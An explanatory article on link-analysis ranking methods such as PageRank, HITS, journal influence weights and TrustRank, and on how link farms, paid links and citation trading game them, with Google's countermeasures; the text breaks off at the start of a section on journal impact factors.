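# Link-analysis ranking as aggregated judgment, and how it gets gamed

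## How links and citations are turned into a ranking

Link-analysis ranking methods order items using the references among them, such as links between web pages, citations between journals or ratings between people. Each reference counts as a judgment in favor of the item that receives it. The methods combine these judgments into one score per item, usually giving more weight to judgments from those who score well themselves. The best-known method is PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page made part of the Google search engine in 1998. By then, researchers had been ranking scientific journals in a similar way for two decades. Related calculations now help rank chatbots, choose web pages for training AI models and decide which strangers to trust in an online network. When a high rank brings readers, money or jobs, some people create references just to raise their rank.

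### Why a link can count as a judgment

All of these methods start from a link graph, a set of items (nodes) and the directed links between them. In *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, a paper on web search that first appeared as an IBM research report in May 1997, Cornell University computer scientist Jon Kleinberg wrote that hyperlinks "encode a considerable amount of latent human judgment". He reasoned that a page's creator confers some authority on another page by linking to it. Such links often provide information that the linked page's text lacks. More than a million pages then used the word "Harvard", and the university's home page was not the one that used it most often or most prominently. The home pages of Honda and Toyota had no reason to contain the phrase "automobile manufacturers", but people who compiled lists of car makers linked to them.

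The case for pooling many such judgments goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 proved what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently on a question with one right and one wrong answer, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. That figure approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding more voters lowers the figure further.

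Copying reduces the gain and can eliminate it. If everyone copies the same voter, the majority of the 101 is right 55% of the time, as often as that one voter. If ten voters copy an eleventh while the other 90 decide for themselves, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If twenty copy a twenty-first, the figure is about 58%, hardly better than a single voter. The totals don't reveal the loss, because each case still has 101 ballots.

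A link graph carries information about quality only if the people who make the links pick good items more often than chance would, and do so at least partly independently. That independence is fragile because people link to what they have found, and they tend to find what already ranks high. Each person must also have only one vote, as in an election, but on the web a single person can make any number of pages and put any number of links on each. A link is evidence of an opinion only if making it uses up or risks something the linker values, such as space in a reference list, readers' patience or their own reputation. Otherwise, the number of links measures effort or budget.

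Kleinberg recognized that many links don't express a judgment about the page they point to, even when nobody means any harm. Some are for navigation ("Click here to return to the main menu") and others are paid advertisements. A web design firm may also put its own address at the foot of every page it builds for a client. As crude remedies, he discarded all links between pages of the same domain and suggested a cap, typically of four to eight, on the number of pages from one domain that could point to any given page, though he did not use the cap in his own experiments.

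### Ranking journals by the standing of their citers

The idea of weighting judges by their own standing is much older than the web. *Spectral Ranking* (Vigna, 2009) traces the mathematics to Edmund Landau in 1915 and to later work by the sociologist John Seeley and the mathematician Claude Berge. The common idea is to find a set of scores that stays the same when each node's score is recomputed from the scores of the nodes that point to it. Such a set of scores is an eigenvector of the matrix of links. Leo Katz added damping in 1953 by scoring each person on the number of chains of endorsement that end at them, with long chains counting exponentially less than short ones. Charles Hubbell (1965) gave each person some standing from outside the network and added the endorsements to it. PageRank uses both ideas.

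Citation counting has a separate history. In 1927 Gross and Gross tallied the references in one year of the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* to find out which journals Pomona College's chemistry library needed. Eugene Garfield's impact factor, the mean number of citations in a given year to a journal's papers from the previous two years, made such counts a standard measure. In 1976 Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin objected that the impact factor favored journals that publish long papers, so that Garfield's nine highest-scoring titles were all review journals. They also objected that it ignored the difference between fields with long reference lists, such as biochemistry, and fields with short ones, such as astronomy, and that it gave a citation from an obscure journal the same weight as one from a prestigious one.

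Their alternative, which Pinski and Narin, in *Citation Influence for Journal Aggregates of Scientific Publications*, worked out for physics, starts from a table of who cites whom. Write C(k,i) for the number of references that journal k gives to journal i, and S(i) for the total number of references that journal i gives. The influence weight W of a journal is

W(i) = [sum over all k of W(k) × C(k,i)] / S(i).

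To compute a journal's weight, Pinski and Narin multiplied each citation it received by the citing journal's weight, added the results, and divided by the number of references the journal made. Because each weight depends on the others, they started every journal at 1 and recalculated until the weights stabilized. The first round gives a citation count adjusted for journal size, close to what Garfield used, and later rounds account for the weights of the citing journals.

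Multiplying a journal's influence weight by S(i) gives its total influence, T(i). Substituting T(k)/S(k) for W(k) in the equation turns it into

T(i) = sum over all k of T(k) × C(k,i)/S(k).

In this method, each journal divides its total influence among the journals it cites, in proportion to how often it cites them. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (2024) points out that this is PageRank without damping. The paper compares PageRank with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates competitors' strength from their wins and losses.

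The same citations can rank journals differently depending on whether influence is measured per reference, per article or in total. Of four physics journals that Pinski and Narin compared, *Physical Review Letters* had the highest influence weight per reference, at 3.42 against 2.10 for *Reviews of Modern Physics*. Per article, *Reviews of Modern Physics* led by 246 to 38, because a review article carried about 117 references and a letter about 11. *Physical Review* had the lowest weight per reference (1.42) but by far the largest total influence, because it published 3,648 papers in the year.

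Pinski and Narin also wrote that any citation measure assumes "the free flow of citations in the referencing marketplace". Their example of a violation was an editor who limits how often authors may refer to other journals. An editor who presses authors to cite certain journals would also violate this assumption.

### PageRank step by step

PageRank applies the same circular principle to web pages, with an addition that makes the calculation work on a graph as untidy as the web. The score r(j) of page j is

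r(j) = (1 − c)/N + c × [sum of r(i)/out(i) over all pages i that link to j],

where N is the number of pages, out(i) is the number of links on page i, and c is the damping factor, commonly 0.85. A page receives a small fixed amount, (1 − c)/N, whatever its links. It also receives a share of the score of every page that links to it. A linking page splits its contribution equally among its links, so a link from a page with two links is worth fifty times as much as a link from an equally ranked page with a hundred.

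Brin and Page explained the formula with an imaginary "random surfer". At each step, the surfer follows a random link on the current page with probability c, or gets bored and jumps to a random page on the web with probability 1 − c. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. At c = 0.85, the surfer follows between five and six links on average between jumps.

Without the jumps, a surfer following links could get stuck, as Franceschet (2010) explains in *PageRank*. Some pages have no outgoing links, and some groups of pages link only to one another. The standard remedy for a page without outgoing links is to let the surfer jump from it to a random page. An occasional jump from every page lets the surfer leave closed groups. With both remedies, the surfer can reach any page from any other, and the Perron–Frobenius theorem, from the early twentieth century,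 guarantees that exactly one set of scores satisfies the equation.

Brin and Page (2012), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine*, a reprint of their 1998 article, make two slips in describing the formula. They give the fixed amount as 1 − d, where d is the damping factor, and state that all scores add up to one. With that constant, the scores add up to the number of pages, provided that every page has a link. They also describe d as the probability of getting bored, whereas in the formula it is the probability of following a link. Neither slip changes the order of the pages.

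The usual procedure for a graph the size of the web gives every page the same starting score, applies the formula to all pages at once, and repeats with the new scores. Nobody solves the equation directly at that scale. The error shrinks roughly as the damping factor raised to the number of rounds. At a damping factor of 0.85, according to Franceschet, 43 rounds give three digits of accuracy and 142 give ten. Brin and Page could rank 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

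In a graph of four pages, A links to B and C, B links to C, C links to A, and D links to C. The table gives the scores at the start, after each of the first three rounds, and once they have settled. The last column is for a variant in which the surfer may jump only to A.

| Page | Incoming links | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final | Final, jumps only to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
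| A | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.521 | 0.291 | 0.373 | 0.452 |
| B | 1 | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.259 | 0.196 | 0.192 |
| C | 3 | 0.250 | 0.569 | 0.298 | 0.413 | 0.394 | 0.356 |
| D | 0 | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0 |

Page A has one incoming link and scores nearly as high as C, which has three. C links only to A, so A receives 85% of C's score, or 0.335, plus the fixed 0.038. C receives 0.158 from A (which splits its score between B and C), 0.166 from B and 0.032 from D. Brin and Page wanted a single link to be able to count this much. They thought a page with one link from the front page of Yahoo, then a directory compiled by hand, was generally worth looking at.

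The same arithmetic shows that a high score may depend on a single link. If C links to D instead of A, A drops from 0.373 to 0.038, and D rises from 0.038 to 0.438. Everything A had beyond the fixed amount came from one person's opinion, and the jury theorem gives no reason to trust the score more than that opinion. PageRank gives more weight to the opinions of highly ranked judges, which helps if they are better judges and hurts if they are merely prominent.

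The restart set is the set of pages to which the surfer may jump. In ordinary PageRank it contains every page. Brin and Page noted that it could instead contain a single page or a group of pages, which would allow a personal ranking for each user and could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". In the four-page graph, if the restart set contains only A, D's score is zero because no chain of links leads from A to D. D's link to C then adds nothing to C's score, and neither would links from a thousand more pages like D. Search engineers later used this as a defense in TrustRank, where the restart set consists of trusted seeds, which are pages that people have checked.

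With this protection, whoever picks the restart set strongly influences the result. In the last column, A now comes first largely because it is the restart page. If the surfer restarts at C instead, C leads with 0.452 to A's 0.384. Brin and Page's "nearly impossible" is also too strong, because trust flows along every link out of the restart set, and a manipulator who obtains one link from a page the surfer reaches can influence the ranking again.

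Kleinberg's method, known as HITS or "hubs and authorities", dates from the same years but assumes a different pattern of endorsement. Leading journals in a field cite one another, so Pinski and Narin could let authorities endorse each other directly. Competing car makers or search engines do not link to one another, but more or less anonymous pages, which Kleinberg called hubs, list them side by side. His procedure took the 200 or so best text matches for a query and added pages that link to them or receive links from them, giving a set of 1,000 to 5,000 pages. Every page in the set got two scores. Its authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. Repeating the two sums, and rescaling each time, leads to stable values.

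Hubs filtered out pages that were merely popular. For the query "java", counting incoming links within the set put two proper Java sites at the top, along with advertisements for Caribbean vacations and the home page of Amazon Books. The vacation pages had many links, but not from pages that also linked to Java sites. The weakness of the design, as Franceschet notes, is that anyone can raise a page's hub score by adding outgoing links to good pages, which is easier than getting incoming links. A page with a high hub score can then raise the scores of the other pages it links to.

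### What the axioms pin down

There are more than a hundred measures of importance in networks, and Google's success does not show that PageRank suits journals or chatbots. One way to justify a particular formula is to list simple properties that a ranking method should have and then prove that only one method has them all. This approach comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. Ranking web pages is an unusual case because the pages are both the voters and the candidates.

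Altman and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Ranking Systems*, proved such a theorem for PageRank using five axioms. Under *isomorphism*, the ranking depends only on the pattern of links, not on the names of the pages. Under *self edge*, a page that adds a link to itself moves up relative to the others, whose order does not change. Under *vote by committee*, a page can route its links through any number of new pages that copy them without changing the order. Under *collapsing*, merging two pages that have the same outgoing links and no supporters in common does not change the order of the other pages. *Proxy* applies, for example, to a page with five outgoing links and five equally ranked supporters that link to nothing else. Deleting that page and linking each supporter directly to a different one of the page's targets does not change the order of the remaining pages.

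Any ranking method that satisfies all five produces the same order as PageRank. The theorem covers only PageRank without damping, on graphs where every page can be reached from every other, which is not true of the web. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Was and Skibski, 2020) removes both limits with six axioms for the damped version, and also allows pages to start with unequal weights. Under these axioms, an isolated page has no effect on other pages, a link has no effect on pages that cannot be reached from its source, and repeating all the links on a page changes no scores. If two pages have equal scores and the same number of outgoing links, swapping the targets of a link from each also changes no scores. Merging two pages with identical outgoing links adds their scores together and leaves other pages' scores unchanged. An isolated page's score equals its starting weight.

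In 2004, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij showed that their "invariant method" for ranking journals is the only one that meets five conditions. The method is close to Pinski and Narin's influence per publication, with a correction for the average length of reference lists. Three of the conditions are that the names of journals do not matter, that longer reference lists in a journal do not give it more weight, and that splitting a journal into several does not change relative standings. The other two tie the method to a simple rule for two journals and require larger comparisons to be consistent with smaller ones.

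Such theorems show exactly what the method assumes, which can be a reason to reject it. Was and Skibski give the example of tennis, where researchers have applied PageRank by drawing a link from the loser of each match to the winner. Repeating all of a page's links the same number of times doesn't change the ranking, so the top player would still rank first if each of their defeats were counted 1,000 times. This property is useful on the web because it stops anyone from gaining influence by pasting in the same links repeatedly, but in tennis the repeated links are real defeats, which it is absurd to ignore.

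Critics have also questioned the axioms themselves. Serrano (2004), in *The Measurement of Intellectual Influence: the Views of a Sceptic*, identified a sixth property that the invariant method violates, and doubted the appeal of the original five once one distinguishes between types of citation. *On the Axiomatic Foundations of Ranking Systems*, by Altman and Tennenholtz, raises a more general obstacle involving two demands that sound reasonable. *Transitivity* requires, roughly, that an item with more and stronger supporters rank higher. *Ranked independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the order of two items depend only on how their supporters rank against each other. In the journal version, Altman and Tennenholtz (2008) proved that no general method satisfies both.

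None of the axioms refers to whether a page is accurate or a paper correct, and the isomorphism axiom prevents scores from depending on it. Two webs with the same pattern of links receive identical scores, even if the links in one lead to sound information and those in the other lead to hoaxes. In the four-page graph, A scores 0.373 whether C's author linked to a reliable source or fell for a fraud. Scores can reflect accuracy only through the judgment of the people who make the links. The jury theorem describes the conditions under which this happens. It assumes that voters are independent and better than chance, and nothing in a link graph establishes either assumption.

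### Links that carry no judgment

Gaming a ranking means making links, citations or votes that don't reflect a judgment of the item they point to, to change that item's score. This includes links that someone buys, trades, extorts or generates by machine. It excludes honest mistakes and the copying of other people's opinions, although both can distort a ranking as badly.

PageRank's design prevents some of this manipulation. Repeating a link gains nothing, and Was and Skibski point out that making several copies of a page to collect links separately gains nothing either. But a page can gain by changing its own links. In the four-page graph, suppose the owner of B replaces its link to C with a link to A. A is the only page that links to B, so part of the score B passes to A comes directly back. B's score rises from 0.196 to 0.234, although no other page has changed its links. C falls from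 0.394 to 0.266 and loses first place to A.

The self-edge axiom describes an even simpler way to raise a score. In the version without damping, a page with one outgoing link doubles its score relative to every other page by adding a link to itself. A search engine can easily ignore self-links, but Altman and Tennenholtz remark that a new page with a single link back to the original has the same effect, and a search engine cannot tell from the links alone whether that link is a genuine endorsement. Pinski and Narin's influence weight resists self-citation, at least in the case of two journals, which they worked out in full. In that case, the ratio of the weights depends only on how often the two journals cite each other. Total influence is not protected in this way.

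A few forged votes can overturn a majority. In the earlier example, 101 independent voters are each right 55% of the time, and their majority is right 84% of the time. If ten forged ballots for the wrong answer are added, the majority is right only about half the time, even though the honest voters are as competent and independent as before. With twenty forged ballots, it is right about 16% of the time, the same as a jury of 101 people who are each right 45% of the time. On the web, the forged ballots are link farms, groups of pages that exist to raise a target's score. In networks of people, they are false identities under one controller, and their use is called a Sybil attack. The cost of either depends on the price of a page or an account, which has been close to zero for much of the web's history.

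## Link farms and Google Search

Ordinary PageRank gives every page a small score before anyone links to it. A link farm collects those small scores from many pages and channels them to one. How much this yields depends on how the pages link to each other, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) analyzed in a set of theorems in *Link Spam Alliances*. In their experience, spammers already used every technique they described, and the theorems only quantified the practice.

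### What a thousand pages are worth

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, then at Stanford University, considered a spammer who wants to promote one target page and controls k other pages, which they called boosting pages. The spammer can make these pages link to anything, but each one costs money to register, host and maintain, which limits k.

In the best farm, every boosting page links to the target and nowhere else, and the target links back to some or all of the boosting pages and nowhere else. If no outside page links to the farm, the target's score is

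r = (ck + 1) / ((1 + c) × N),

where c is the damping factor and N is the number of pages on the web.

The formula follows from adding up what reaches the target. PageRank gives each of the k boosting pages the fixed amount (1 − c)/N, and each passes the fraction c of it to the target. The target also has its own fixed amount. Together these come to (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N. The target then sends the fraction c of its score to the boosting pages, which send the fraction c of that back, so c² of the target's score returns to it:

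r = (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N + c² × r.

Solving for r gives the formula, because 1 − c² equals (1 − c)(1 + c).

With c = 0.85 and 1,000 boosting pages, the fixed amounts alone give the target a score about 128 times that of an average page, which is 1/N. The target's links back to the boosting pages multiply this by 3.6, to 460 times the average. Each additional boosting page adds about 0.46 of an average page's score, no matter how large the farm already is.

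The random surfer model helps explain why this design is the best one. A surfer who lands anywhere in the farm can't leave it by following links, and visits the target on every second step until the surfer gets bored. If the boosting pages linked to one another, the surfer would take longer to reach the target, with a 15% chance of getting bored at each step. If any page linked outside the farm, the surfer could leave through that link.

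### Why farms form alliances

Even in the best single farm, the surfer spends half the time on boosting pages, whose rank is of no use to the spammer. Two spammers can fix this together. Each deletes the links from the target to the boosting pages, and the two targets link only to each other. A surfer who reaches either target then moves back and forth between the two. If one farm has k boosting pages and the other has m, the first target scores

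(ck + c²m) / ((1 + c) × N) + 1/N.

For two farms of 1,000 boosting pages, that is 851 times the average page for each target, up from 460.

The alliance does not change the two farms' combined score, which is 2,002 times the average page's score. When the farms work separately, the two targets have 920 of this between them. In the alliance, the targets have 1,702, because each boosting page has only its fixed 0.15.

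A larger farm also gains from a smaller partner. If the farms have 1,000 and 2,000 boosting pages, the smaller farm's target score rises from 460 to 1,242 and the larger farm's from 919 to 1,310. If all the boosting pages linked to both targets instead, each target would score 690, so the larger farm's owner would have no reason to agree.

Removing the links to the boosting pages can stop search engines from finding those pages, because search engines find pages by following links. A page they never find contributes nothing. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina noted that spammers can get round this by putting each boosting page on its own domain, since search engines usually visit every registered domain.

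With more than two farms, each target's score depends on how the targets link to one another. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina considered ten farms with 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 boosting pages. The targets can form a ring, where each links to the next, or a complete core, where each links to all the others. Their formulas give these target scores, as multiples of the average page's score.

| Farm | Boosting pages | Alone | In a ring | In a complete core |
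|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1,000 | 460 | 3,584 | 4,152 |
| Fifth | 5,000 | 2,298 | 5,076 | 4,618 |
| Largest | 10,000 | 4,595 | 4,322 | 5,200 |

The largest farm loses about 6% by joining the ring, so its owner would do better to leave, or could charge the others for staying. In the complete core every farm gains, and the smallest gains most. Existing members benefit from a newcomer only if it is roughly as large as their average or a little larger. For example, two farms with 10 and 20 boosting pages should admit a third only if it brings at least 16.

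Spammers can choose from many of these patterns. The targets get the same combined score in any arrangement where each target can reach every other by links, directly or through other targets. For four farms there are 1,606 such arrangements, so spammers can easily switch to another if a search engine looks for particular patterns.

### What a link from outside adds

Real farms rarely live on their own pages alone. Spammers also get links from pages they don't control, for example by posting on an unmoderated message board or getting into a web directory. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina called these hijacked links, and the score that arrives through them leakage. A page with a score of s and n outgoing links leaks s/n. If the total leakage is λ, the target of the best single farm gains

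cλ / (1 − c²),

or about 3.1 times λ. This is the same gain that λ × N/(1 − c) more boosting pages would bring. A link from a page that scores 1,500 times the average and has ten outgoing links is therefore worth as much as 1,000 boosting pages.

The spammer can't choose how much score such pages leak, but can try to collect more links, preferably from high-scoring pages. The farm then multiplies the score it receives. Without links from the target back to its boosting pages, the target would gain only 0.85 times λ.

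### Starting from trusted pages

A link farm without outside links gets all its PageRank from the fixed amount that the algorithm gives every page. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed giving this amount only to trusted seed pages and leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged.

A farm then scores exactly zero if no chain of links leads to it from a trusted seed, as page D did in the four-page graph when the surfer could jump only to A. Links inside the farm can only circulate score that comes in from outside, so adding pages to the farm doesn't raise its score.

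TrustRank assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones, because their authors have little reason to. Gyöngyi and colleagues called this assumption "approximate isolation." It still holds when bad pages link to good ones, as they often do.

Choosing the seeds took most of the effort. Gyöngyi and colleagues worked with the August 2003 index of the AltaVista search engine, grouping several billion pages into 31 million sites. Since trust flows outward through links, they wanted seeds that linked, directly or indirectly, to many sites, and they found candidates by running PageRank with all the links reversed. Many of the top candidates were spam, partly because some spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a large hand-edited catalogue of websites, and so had an enormous number of outgoing links. Removing sites that no major web directory listed cut the first 25,000 candidates to about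 7,900. Gyöngyi checked the top 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178 that were free of spam and run by an identifiable organization, such as a government body, university or company.

To test the result, they sorted the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each holding 5% of the total score. The first group had 86 sites, the second 665 and the last 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each group. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable for the test, and 135 of those were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the usable sites from the second group and 50% of those from the ninth and tenth. Sites in the second group scored about 2,300 times the average, which by the farm formula takes around 5,000 boosting sites.

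Ranking the sites by TrustRank and dividing them into groups the same sizes as PageRank's left virtually no spam in the top five groups. Spam sites from PageRank's second group fell by seven groups on average, while reputable sites mostly stayed where they were.

TrustRank did less well further down the ranking. Among the sampled sites in its top ten groups, 14% were spam, hardly better than the 18% in the whole sample, and 45% of the good sites were lower down. More than 13 million sites, over a third of the total, had no incoming links and all scored zero, so the method can't distinguish a new, good site that nobody has linked to yet from an isolated farm. The evaluation also relied on Gyöngyi alone to decide which sites were spam, after watching professionals at work, because the researchers couldn't find an expert at a search company with time to spare.

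Under TrustRank, a spammer needs links from trusted pages more than extra boosting pages. The term that contains k disappears from the farm formula and only cλ/(1 − c²) remains, so one boosting page helps as much as a million. A single link from a page with a trust score gives the whole farm a score above zero. Gyöngyi and colleagues described two ways to get such a link without paying. The spammer can post a link on a good site's message board, or set up a "honey pot", a page that combines useful material, such as copies of Unix manuals, with hidden links to the spam. When people link to the manuals, trust passes to the spam. In their example of a seven-page web, one careless link from a good page gave a bad page a score of 0.13, higher than the 0.12 of one good page. Another good page, which no page linked to, scored zero.

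Buying a link works in the same way. A trusted page's author would otherwise have no reason to link to spam, and the payment gives them one.

### How much of a score is suspicious

A search engine can keep PageRank and compare a page's ordinary score with the score it would have if only known good pages received the fixed amount. The difference, as a share of the ordinary score, is the page's relative spam mass. A page that owes its rank to a farm loses nearly all of it in the second calculation, so its relative spam mass is close to 100%. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina reported that this method flagged about 25,000 of the 31 million AltaVista sites, and that about 95% of these were targets of very large link farms.

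They and two colleagues at Yahoo published the full method in 2006 as *Link Spam Detection Based on Mass Estimation*. In a test on Yahoo's graph of 73 million hosts, it found tens of thousands that were targets of heavy link spamming. It also wrongly flagged many Polish sites and sites belonging to the Chinese trading company Alibaba, because few links led to them from the list of known good pages. The remedy was to add good pages from such a group to the list, but someone first has to notice that the group is underrepresented.

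Links from reputable pages also hide a farm from this test. The farm of 1,000 boosting pages has a target score of 460 and a spam mass of 100%. If it gets a link that leaks twice the average page's score, all of it originating from known good pages, the target's score rises to 466 and its spam mass falls to 98.7%. Enough such links to leak 150 times the average would double the original score to 920 and halve the spam mass to 50%.

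Other methods look for signs of how a farm was built. Spammers often build large farms with software, so many of the pages have exactly the same number of links. Dennis Fetterly and colleagues found that most pages in such unusual clusters were spam. Another method looks for groups of pages that amplify the score they receive from outside. At c = 0.85, a group can multiply that score by at most about 6.7, and the targets of an alliance come close to this limit. But bloggers who often link to each other can have the same effect, so a search engine needs other evidence that a tightly linked group is spam.

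### J. C. Penney's links

The best-documented case of paid links involves J. C. Penney, an American department store chain with more than 1,100 stores. For several months, including the 2010 Christmas season, it ranked at or near the top of Google's results for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs", "furniture" and dozens of other terms. It came first for "Samsonite carry on luggage", ahead of Samsonite. David Segal reported the case in *The New York Times* in February 2011, in *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search*.

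The newspaper asked Doug Pierce, a search specialist at the New York firm Blue Fountain Media, to find out why. Pierce found 2,015 pages with phrases such as "casual dresses" or "little black dress" that linked directly to the main page for dresses on Penney's site. Most of the pages had nothing to do with clothes. Links appeared on a site about nuclear engineering, a casino site and a Bulgarian property portal. Segal concluded that someone had paid for thousands of links on hundreds of sites. Penney said it had not authorized the links or known about them.

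These pages belonged to existing sites rather than to a link farm, and some of those sites had links of their own from elsewhere. The clickable words of their links also indicated what the target was supposed to be about. Search engines use those words to help decide which queries a page suits, so a link that reads "evening dresses" supports the page for that query as well as in general.

The *Times* sent its evidence to Google, where Matt Cutts, head of the team that fights web spam, confirmed that the links broke the company's rules. Google then lowered Penney's positions by hand. At 7 p.m. on February 9, Penney was 1st for "Samsonite carry on luggage", and two hours later it was 71st. For "living room furniture" it fell from 1st to 68th. Its average position across 59 search terms that the newspaper followed fell from 1.3 on February 1 to 52 on February 10. Penney dismissed its search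 consulting firm, SearchDex.

Before the article appeared, Google had already caught Penney's site breaking its rules three times, most recently in November 2010. Each time it lowered the site's rank but didn't check later whether the practice had stopped. The scheme lasted through the most valuable shopping weeks of the year and ended when a newspaper asked questions. Segal's article also shows that the damage was limited, since Penney said that only 7% of its site's traffic came from unpaid search results.

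### From punishing links to ignoring them

Google's next major step was an automatic change, released on April 24, 2012 and soon known as Penguin. It lowered the rank of sites that broke Google's rules, including those with manipulative links. Google expected it to noticeably affect about 3.1% of English-language searches. A site that had cleaned up its links could not recover until Google ran the process again, sometimes more than a year later.

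Penguin also created a new way to cheat. A site's owner doesn't control who links to it, so if bad links lower a site's rank, a competitor can buy bad links that point to it. In October 2012, Google gave owners a tool to disavow links they didn't want counted.

Google made Penguin part of its core ranking system in September 2016. According to *Google's Backlink Policy in 2026*, a guide by the marketing firm BlueTree Digital, Google has since updated Penguin's data as it revisits pages and devalued spam in a more targeted way. In December 2022, Google began using SpamBrain, its AI-based spam detection system, to find sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on.

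When Google discounts a bad link instead of penalizing the page it points to, there is no point in sabotaging a rival with bad links. This is also milder on link buyers, who lose the benefit of the link and the money they spent on it. Google tells site owners that once its systems have removed the effect of spam links, cleaning up will not restore the rank those links produced. Google says a site that lost rank for other kinds of spam may recover if Google's systems detect over a period of months that it is following the rules.

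Selling links can also hurt the seller's site. In April 2026, John Mueller of Google wrote on Bluesky that if the company's systems find that a site's links are unhelpful or break its policies, "we may end up ignoring all links out from that site". Google has done this for years, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Ignore Links From Sites That Spam & Violate Policies* (2026). This effectively removes all of the site's outgoing links from the link graph. An honest page that received a sincere link from the site loses the benefit of that link, and its owner may never learn why.

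### How Google uses links today

Google relies less on links for ranking than it did in 1998, but it has not abandoned them. An older version of its spam policies said that Google uses links as a factor in determining the relevance of pages. Under the current version, a link to or from a site is spam if its main purpose is to influence rankings. Examples include paying for links with money, goods or services.

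The best evidence of how Google's ranking system works internally comes from the US government's antitrust case against the company. To prepare for the 2025 hearings on remedies, Google's expert witness, the computer scientist James Allan, spoke to two of the company's engineers, and notes of both calls became exhibits. According to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak said that Google uses more than 100 raw signals and that PageRank is still one of the factors in its measures of page quality.

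The second set of notes, the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), describes two separate uses of links. As "anchors", links are one of three basic signals of whether a page is relevant to a query, along with the words on the page and users' clicks. Penney's "evening dresses" links could have worked this way. Links also contribute, through PageRank, to a separate quality score that is mostly the same whatever the query. The notes describe PageRank as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source".

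That description is closer to TrustRank than to Brin and Page's published formula, in which every page is a starting point. The remedies opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), quotes the sentence and calls PageRank "a key quality signal". But the court's own explanation, that PageRank reflects how many links a page has and how important they are, fits the older version better. The court didn't need to settle the difference, and neither document explains how Google picks its good sources or measures the distance. The notes summarize a conversation held with Google's lawyers present and are not sworn testimony.

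A patent by Nissan Hajaj, which Google applied for in 2006, describes a method Google may use, though the patent doesn't prove that it does. The method starts from a set of seed pages, gives every link a length and ranks pages by how short the path from the seeds is. If Google does use it, a farm with no path from a seed is infinitely far away and gains nothing, as under TrustRank. Adding boosting pages would not shorten any path from the seeds, but a single link from a page near a seed would shorten the path to the pages it leads to. Spammers would then have even more reason to concentrate on getting a few good links.

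Google has also had to deal with spam that did not need bought links. Nayak recalled that advertisers built large websites full of useless articles to show ads to visitors from Google, which at the time judged quality partly by how many documents linked to a page. Kim recalled that these "content farms" paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. In response, Google set up a page quality team around 2008 and developed new signals. Nayak said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, partly because they are easy to manipulate, so clicks are not a safe replacement for links.

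Before ranking pages, Google also gives the ones it crawls a spam score, which helps it decide which pages to leave out of its index and how often to revisit them. The court ordered Google to share that score with qualified competitors but let it keep its quality measures, including PageRank, private.

Google now updates its spam systems several times a year. Its list shows one spam update in 2025, which began on August 26 and took nearly 27 days. The updates of March, June and August 2026 each took less than three days. Another began on September 24 (Southern, 2026, *Google Rolls Out September 2026 Spam Update Globally*) and ended in October (Schwartz, 2026, *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report*). The latest, in December, came with new guidance on why a site can't reverse some of its ranking losses (Montti, 2026, *Google Announces December 2026 Spam Update*). Google seldom says what a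 spam update targets. Search Engine Roundtable found nothing specifically new in the announcement of the August 2025 update. The last update on Google's list with "link spam" in its name was in December 2022.

Some manipulation has moved inside trusted sites. Since 2024, Google has had a policy against publishing third-party content on a reputable website just to exploit that site's reputation in search. In a link graph, this is more effective than a hijacked link because the spammer's page sits on the trusted site, which usually links to it from its own menus, and the page looks like the host's own work to the search engine. Enforcing the policy lowers the rank of other people's businesses, so it can face legal limits. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), the company agreed in August to adjust its enforcement in the European Economic Area after discussions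 with the European Commission. Google also warned that too broad a reading of the EU's Digital Markets Act could keep it from dealing with real threats to its results.

### How much spam gets through

Google has said for years that it keeps more than 99% of visits from its search results free of spam. In April 2024, it said that recent changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in the results by 45%. It didn't publish the data behind either figure.

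*Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), by Janek Bevendorff and colleagues in Germany, tracked the results of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 7,392 product-review queries over a year. Most of the results contained affiliate links, which earn the author a commission when a reader buys something, although only a small share of product reviews on the web did. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text. All three search engines let through large-scale affiliate spam campaigns. Google's results improved somewhat over the year, but the quality of the text declined on all three.

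Google replied that the study looked narrowly at product reviews and didn't reflect the overall quality of its search. It also pointed out that the study had found Google improving and outperforming its rivals. The objection about scope is fair, since people who search for product reviews are unusually valuable to spammers. But Google and the study also measure different things. A thin review with affiliate links may comply with Google's spam policies, so a search engine full of such reviews could still report that more than 99% of its visits are free of spam.

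## Journals that trade citations

A web page can't pass on more score than it has, however many links it carries, so spammers need many pages to raise one target's score. The journal impact factor has no such limit because it counts every citation in full, whichever journal it comes from. A single review article with several hundred references can therefore raise a journal's impact factor the way a link farm raises a page's score.

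### How few citations it takes

Clarivate, a data company, publishes impact factors every June in its *Journal Citation Reports*. A journal's impact factor for 2025 is the number of citations in 2025 to anything it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years.

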